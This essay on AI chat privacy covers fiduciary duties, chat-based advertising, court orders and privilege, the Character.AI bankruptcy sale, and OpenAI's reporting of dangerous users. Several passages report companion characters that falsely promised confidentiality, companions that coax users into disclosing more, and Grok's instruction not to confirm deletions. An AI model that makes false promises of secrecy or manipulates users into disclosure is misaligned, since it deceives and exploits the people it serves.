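A user can't negotiate with a provider as she can with a friend, so some legal scholars want the law to set the terms. The best-known proposal comes from Jack Balkin of Yale, who would make digital companies "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) explains that under Balkin's proposal, companies such as Facebook and Google would owe their users the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their patients and clients.

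Balkin argued from dependence, much as the professions do, but he wanted companies to have narrower duties than doctors have. A company could still make money from personal data, including through advertising, as long as it did not use the data to manipulate or betray the people it came from.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the duty of loyalty further in a 2021 article. They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that go against the best interests of the people who trust them. Among assistants, the rule on design could cover a companion that coaxes a lonely user into revealing more, even if the provider stored everything securely and showed it to nobody.

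In the miscarriage case, the duty of care would require the provider to protect the March conversation from hackers. The duty of confidentiality would forbid it from telling the woman's insurer, and the duty of loyalty would forbid it from using her grief to sell her something.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen doubted that a company could be loyal to users in this way. Most large American technology companies were incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns more when users reveal more and stay online longer, its directors have to choose between shareholders and users. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes Khan and Pozen's charge that the proposal would work only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", by undermining fiduciary law, or both. Khan and Pozen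 also feared that the proposal would make people complacent about large platforms' power and less willing to regulate them more strictly.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) responds to these criticisms. Its main reply to the point about shareholders is that directors must pursue profit within the law. A chemical company's directors do not betray its shareholders by refusing to dump waste illegally. Investment advisers are often corporations with shareholders, and they still owe duties to their clients. If the law required a provider to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to respect that duty before pursuing profit.

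This reply addresses the legal conflict but not the commercial one. A provider whose income depends on exploiting data will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can, and users will rarely have the evidence to object, so Khan and Pozen's second worry remains. Their argument is weaker against a provider that earns its money from subscriptions, which has less to gain from exploiting what users say.

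Even then, the provider has a reason to keep users from leaving. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that language models are similar enough for people to switch easily, so companies use memory to keep them. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) compares switching to changing jobs and having to leave behind an executive assistant who knows all your habits. You might pay a lot to take the assistant with you. The paper asks whether users own their digital memories or "merely rent them".

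A duty of loyalty fairly clearly requires the provider to let the user take her memories elsewhere and to tell her the truth about what it has deleted. Bogen reports that xAI's assistant Grok had an instruction never to confirm to a user that it had changed or forgotten a memory. The instruction avoided false promises, since deletion is hard to guarantee, but it also left users who asked Grok about a deletion without an answer.

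### Advertising based on what users say

A provider can profit from a confidence without revealing it. For example, a shop might pay to reach people who are likely to buy baby clothes. The provider's software could use people's conversations to decide who sees the advertisement, without sharing those conversations with the shop. A rule that forbids only disclosure would permit this, but the D.C. Bar's rule against lawyers profiting from a client's confidences would forbid it.

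Advertising based on chats already exists. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them, starting that December. It said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. It promised not to sell conversations to advertisers and to keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects, including health.

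Those exclusions would help the woman in the baby-shower case, but perhaps not enough. If she asked in January which pram fits in a small car, software could reasonably class her as a shopper rather than a patient. She might then see advertisements for prams in April. Each one would remind her of the miscarriage, without the kind words an assistant might have added.

In 2018, the journalist Gillian Brockell kept seeing advertisements for baby products after her son was stillborn. She wrote an open letter to technology companies, arguing that if their software could detect her pregnancy, it should also have been able to detect that her baby had died. Her complaint is awkward for providers, because doing what she asked would mean learning about the stillbirth as well. A provider can avoid this problem by not using any information related to pregnancy for advertising.

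Bogen expects the pressure to advertise to grow, because AI companies need to raise money for computing power. She fears they will use what they know about users to push products or political views, or to keep people talking longer. Helen Toner, who introduces Bogen's essay, recalls reports that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold this information to advertisers. For example, a teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie might see an advertisement for beauty products.

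That history is a good reason for suspicion, though it does not show that AI providers have done the same. The Facebook example also shows why consent is not enough. A user who agreed to "relevant advertising" probably did not expect an advertiser to reach her an hour after she told an assistant that she hated her face. A company loyal to her would not allow this, even if she had agreed to it.

### Court orders and the privilege for AI chats

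Even a provider that never advertised would have to obey a valid court order. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that keeping these chats broke its promises to users. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep those already saved under the order. In January 2026 the court upheld an order for OpenAI to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

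The people in those chats had no part in the dispute. A lawsuit can also reach a doctor's patient files, but patients can usually invoke laws that specifically protect medical records. ChatGPT users had to rely largely on OpenAI for protection, and OpenAI was also defending its own interests.

In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people told ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that these conversations should have protection like those with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. He was asking for a privilege, which is a right to keep certain conversations out of court. A privilege is stronger than a promise of confidentiality, because a court can usually make your best friend testify about what you told him even if he swore never to repeat it.

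A federal judge in New York considered the question for lawyers in February 2026. After learning that prosecutors were investigating him, Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home.

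In Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, the judge held that the prosecutors could read them. He gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply:

1. Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner had not been talking to one.
2. The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said that it collected what users typed, used it for training, and might disclose it to others, including regulators.
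3. Heppner was not using Claude to get legal advice from it, and Claude itself said that it could not give any. The judge thought this reason was a closer call.

A related rule protects material that lawyers and their agents prepare for a case. It did not help Heppner either, because he had acted on his own. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have counted as the lawyer's agent. Rakoff also held that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had lost the privilege for that too.

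The second reason has the widest consequences, because most people who use an assistant have accepted a policy of this kind. Rakoff also quoted the January ruling in the OpenAI case, which found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclosed to a provider that keeps them in the normal course of business. This comes close to saying that nobody can expect confidentiality from a company that keeps records. That fits poorly with medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records and patients still expect confidentiality.

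Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and worry about people who cannot easily get legal help. They ask whether a defendant who needed an AI translator to talk to his lawyer would lose the privilege. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reads the decision more narrowly, noting that Rakoff did not rule that using AI always gives up protection and did not decide how a private system or a different privacy policy would affect it. The foundation also contrasts the decision with a Michigan federal court's decision about a person who used ChatGPT while representing themselves.

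*Heppner* has less bearing on a provider's discretion than it might seem to. The FBI took the documents from Heppner's home, so he would have lost them even if Anthropic had disclosed nothing. The case also concerned legal advice, whereas Altman was mostly thinking of people who use ChatGPT as a therapist.

The Supreme Court recognised a therapist's privilege in 1996, in *Jaffee v. Redmond*, because therapy works only if patients speak freely. The same reason applies to users who confide in an assistant if they also get worse help when they hold back. Rakoff, however, quoted the view that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline. Balkin's proposal would create the fiduciary duties, but the assistant would still not be a licensed human professional.

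The user in the baby-shower case might have good reason to want a privilege. In 2023 prosecutors in Ohio charged Brittany Watts with abuse of a corpse after she miscarried at home, but a grand jury declined to indict her. A woman in her position who asked an assistant what to do might create a record that prosecutors could use.

But a broad privilege would hide evidence that courts need, including evidence against providers. Families who sue over a chatbot's advice often rely on the chats to show what it wrote. A sensible privilege would belong to the user, as the privilege for therapy belongs to the patient, so that a company could not use it to protect itself. It would cover conversations in which a user seeks help with her health or legal position, with exceptions for serious danger. Deciding which conversations qualify would be difficult, since a user can ask about a recipe and then her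 marriage in the same chat.

### The sale of Character.AI

A provider can also go bankrupt, and its users' chats may then be sold to pay its creditors. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its users' conversations were among its most valuable assets. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that played friends, therapists and doctors. The proposed sale also covered internet addresses and the risk scores that the company had given some users.

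Some of the characters had promised to keep all this private. Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* quotes one that played a therapist during a test by consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Another told a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission", according to a Justice Department filing reported by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The department called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court. The court then ordered the appointment of one.

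Character.AI's first choice of buyer for the platform made the states more suspicious. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog then dropped their objections to the choice of bidder.

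The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia still objected to the terms. They argued that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked. Character.AI had told users in that policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

The contract of 16 November gave some support to their complaint. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent ended when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for the period afterwards.

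Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories, but under-18s' accounts and data would not move. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

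Excluding minors' accounts addressed one of the strongest objections, at least for minors who had given their real age. For adults, the announcement offered the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards". A commitment in a press release is much weaker than a contract term or a court order. When a doctor sells her practice, the files normally go to another doctor, who owes the patients the same confidentiality. Character.AI's users would have no such assurance unless the court imposed one.

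Deleting every chat would also be a poor solution, because some of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed feared losing a companion more than they feared the company. They might welcome a buyer who kept the platform running. The court could require the buyer to keep the old privacy policy and honour requests for deletion. It could also let users choose whether their chats move, and leave out the chats of anyone who does not reply. These conditions would probably lower the price and leave less for creditors, but creditors have a weak claim to money that comes from breaking a promise to users.

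### When a user seems dangerous

Providers also disclose some conversations on purpose. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its software looks for users who seem to be planning to hurt other people. A small team reviews their conversations and can ban the users. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said that, out of respect for users' privacy, it was not then reporting people who seemed likely to harm only themselves.

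Six months later, an attack in Canada raised the question of whether OpenAI had reported too little. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence but not alerted the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Guardian*.

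British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It bases this on the accounts of whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has yet ruled on the allegation. After the attack, OpenAI said that it had banned the account in 2025 but had not found a credible and imminent risk, which its rules then required for a report. It has since said that it changed its rules and would now report such an account.

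The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI should disclose after the attack. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a court in October to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to produce documents. Without those records, outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers missed a clear threat or saw only the kind of violent talk that many harmless people produce.

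The *Tarasoff* rule, which requires therapists to protect possible victims, is a poor model for an AI provider's duties. A therapist assesses a patient she knows, whereas a provider searches the conversations of everyone who uses its product. Dangerous people are so rare among all users that even a very accurate search would mostly flag harmless people.

Suppose a fraction *b* of the people a system checks are dangerous, and the system flags a fraction *s* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everyone else. The probability that a flagged person is dangerous is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The table uses invented figures. In both columns, the check flags 90% of dangerous people and one harmless person in a thousand.

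| | All users of a large assistant | Patients who have made threats |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 800 million | 10,000 |
| Dangerous people among them | 800 (one in a million) | 100 (one in a hundred) |
| Dangerous people flagged | 720 | 90 |
| Harmless people flagged | About 800,000 | About 10 |
| Flagged people who are dangerous | About 0.09% | About 90% |

No therapist predicts violence this well, as Justice Clark pointed out in *Tarasoff*. The comparison shows only that the same check gives very different results in the two groups. If the provider sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 1,100 people for each dangerous one. Some would be novelists, or teenagers quoting song lyrics. Others would be in a mental health crisis, and an armed officer at the door can itself endanger them.

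Human reviewers can remove most of these mistakes, but only by reading the private conversations of hundreds of thousands of harmless people. A therapist who is unsure what a patient meant can ask him, look at his face and see him again, while a reviewer has only a transcript and may not know the writer's real name or country. But the reviewer does have the writer's exact words, possibly from many months, and does not risk losing a patient by reporting the writer.

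These differences are a good argument against requiring providers to report everything their software flags, but a much weaker excuse for not reporting once a trained person has read a conversation and concluded that the user plans to attack someone. That reviewer knows roughly what a therapist would know after a session, and the possible victims need protection just as much. If British Columbia's allegation is true, OpenAI's staff had reached a similar conclusion, and the difficulty of searching millions of chats does not explain why its leaders overruled them.

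A duty that began only when a person read the chat would give providers a reason not to read chats. To address this, lawmakers could require large providers to have staff review the most serious flags, and to publish how many users they flag, how many of those users' chats staff read, and how many users they report. Outsiders could then see whether a provider was reporting almost nobody or sending the police to thousands of harmless people.

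Banning the user is the easiest response for a provider, but it does little for a possible victim. It ends the company's contact with someone it considers dangerous, much as Poddar's therapist lost contact with him. The user can also open another account. If the threat is serious enough for a ban but not for a report, the assistant could at least ask the user what is going on and suggest someone to call.

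A provider could briefly explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of a first conversation, as psychologists must. It could say that its staff may read a chat that suggests someone is in danger, and that they may tell the police. Some users would then say less, but they would be deciding what to reveal based on what the company does, which users of Character.AI's "therapist" could not do.
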